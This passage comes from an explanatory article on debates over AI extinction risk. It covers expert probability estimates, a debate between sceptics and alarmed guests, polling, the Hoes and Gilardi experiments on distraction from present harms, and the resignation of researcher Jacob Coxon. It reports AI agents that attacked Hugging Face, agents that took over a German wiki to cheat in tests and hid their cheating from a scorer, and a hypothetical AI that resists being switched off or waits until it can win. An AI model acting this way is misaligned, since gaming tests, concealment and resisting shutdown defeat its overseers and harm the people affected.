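| Roman Yampolskiy | A guarantee, if anyone builds a general superintelligence | No change reported |
| Nate Soares | Much more than 10% | No change reported |
| Ed Zitron, a critic of the technology industry | 0% | 1% |
| Andrew McAfee, a researcher at MIT | About 0%, a "rounding error" | No change |

Zitron explained that his move from 0% to 1% reflected the chance of human error with chaotic software that people had connected to critical infrastructure. He still didn't believe that language models would lead to superintelligence or that machines would act on a will of their own, so he had allowed for a different kind of disaster without accepting any of Soares's argument. The shift was about as small as those in the two-month experiment of 2023.

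McAfee conceded more of the facts but did not change his position. He agreed that OpenAI had done a terrible job of containing its agents before the attack on Hugging Face, and that he himself had underestimated AI's progress. But he thought more people would die if AI development slowed. He cited 40,000 road deaths a year and expected self-driving cars to prevent at least 90% of them. He would ask for regulation if an AI took over the self-driving taxis in San Francisco, ran people over and, for a week or a month, resisted attempts to switch it off. This test is clear, but it would give no warning of an AI that waited to act until it could win.

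The July break-in united the guests more than any argument about superintelligence did. All four accepted that it had happened. Soares emphasised that the agents had cheated and tried to hide it, though mainly from an automatic scorer. Zitron objected to blaming "the AI" at all, because companies had built and run it. He and the alarmed guests agreed that those companies were reckless.

They didn't agree on a remedy. Zitron wanted to cut off the companies' computing power and start arresting people. Soares wanted a treaty to monitor large training runs, and Yampolskiy wanted to ban general superintelligence but keep AI systems built for a single task. Still, a sceptic and two people who expect extinction had found a shared demand, which most of the debates about probability have not produced.

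### What the public worries about

Worry about extinction is common, but polls don't show it rising steadily. YouGov found in April 2023 that 46% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. The figure was 37% in March 2025 and 43% that summer. Two years of warnings and much better models therefore seem to have had no large lasting effect on the overall level of concern. These polls were taken before the incidents of 2026, so they can't show the effect of those.

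Survey results on AI risk also depend on wording. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reported in June 2023 on a survey of chief executives about the next five to ten years. Someone who thinks the chance is 1% can honestly say that AI "could" destroy humanity. In a poll that the Future of Life Institute released with its 2025 statement, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or at all. That question is about policy, and people can give this answer without expecting extinction.

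Concern also doesn't necessarily lead people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) say that extinction warnings haven't produced sustained public pressure because people avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to grasp and don't see how the warnings relate to their own lives. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. Several of the researchers work for campaigning organisations, so they know the practical problem well, but a message test can't show what would keep people involved for years.

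Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. In 2024 they ran three online experiments, the first with 3,000 Americans, the second with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third with 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news items about catastrophic risks. Others read about present harms or AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results.

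The table shows how the items about catastrophic risks changed people's ratings. A dash means that Hoes and Gilardi report no figure. They tested many hypotheses, which makes some false positives likely, so they adjusted for this when judging statistical significance.

| What people rated | Study 1, scale of 1–5 | Study 2, scale of 1–10 | Study 3, scale of 1–5 | Study 3, scale of 1–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
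| AI's ability to cause existential harm | +0.28 (significant) | – | +0.25 (significant) | +0.31 |
| AI's ability to cause present harms | +0.18 (significant) | – | +0.12 | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms | – | +0.36 | – | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | – | −0.42 | – | +0.11 |

The items made people somewhat more worried about existential harm. The increase of 0.28 is about 7% of the range of a five-point scale. The only sign of distraction, the fall of 0.42 in the second study, narrowly missed significance and didn't appear in the larger third study. In every group, people thought AI was more able and more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

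A LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, concludes from the study that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes says more cautiously that talk about long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. Her caution is justified, because the experiments measured people's ratings just after they read a few headlines, and a person can rate both dangers highly without having to choose between them. The experiments didn't test the decisions of editors or ministers, who do have to choose what to put on a front page or in a bill.

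### Politicians and the resignation of Jacob Coxon

In March 2023, Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that the proposed six-month pause was too weak and that governments should shut down advanced AI development. The next day a Fox News reporter asked the White House press secretary about his prediction that everyone on Earth would die, and some people in the room laughed.

The subject was soon treated with more respect. At a Senate hearing that May, Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's 2015 sentence about the threat to humanity's existence. He suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, and Altman talked about jobs in reply. When Gary Marcus, another witness, pointed out that Altman hadn't named his worst fear, Altman said it was that the industry would cause significant harm to the world. He didn't mention extinction, though he signed the statement about it two weeks later.

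In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted that statement to the European Parliament. *Big bang, low bar* notes that extinction had by then also come up at the White House and in Downing Street. In November the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and announced a body to examine the most advanced models, the institute that later tested GPT-6 Astra. This is the clearest link between the old debates and government, since organisers from that circle wrote the statement, but politicians wanted to hear about AI that year because of ChatGPT.

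A House of Lords committee considered fears of extinction from AI exaggerated and didn't want them to distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee accepted that lesser catastrophes were possible, partly because there might be no early warning of dangerous abilities.

The warning that reached the most people came from Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the people building AI believed "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that the post drew more than 125 million views. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left before any of his shares vested, so he couldn't profit from exaggerating the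 company's importance.

Some of Coxon's former colleagues agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years above 10%. He added that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, as International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports. Paul Christiano also supported the warning. Their replies show that Coxon didn't invent the belief, but not how many people at the companies share it. Bartlett suggested on his podcast that company heads talk openly about extinction because their staff would otherwise resign and talk about it themselves. Soares agreed, but Bartlett had no data to support the claim.

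Much of the coverage left out an important qualification. Coxon told CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction, and that he feared a system that improved itself faster than people could supervise it. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that things might be out of control by the end of 2027. He also said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he worried that it would have to cut corners as the race became closer.

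His central claim was milder than what Yudkowsky had written in *Time*, but this time hardly anybody laughed. Unlike Yudkowsky, he had helped to build the models, and he spoke two months after the attack on Hugging Face. According to LBC's *They're gambling with our lives* (2026), Reuters had just revealed that a swarm of OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki and used it to cheat in tests. Researchers had already left both companies over safety, so the recent incidents probably explain much of the extra attention.

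Coxon called such attacks "warning shots" and thought they made it easier to imagine American companies informally agreeing to slow down. Amodei published his proposal for pacing AI development within days of Coxon's resignation, but staff had called for something similar in July, so the resignation can't have been its only cause. Lawmakers had also called for stricter oversight of AI agents after the Hugging Face attack. Someone who shares Zitron's view of superintelligence could support that oversight without believing any of the claims about extinction.
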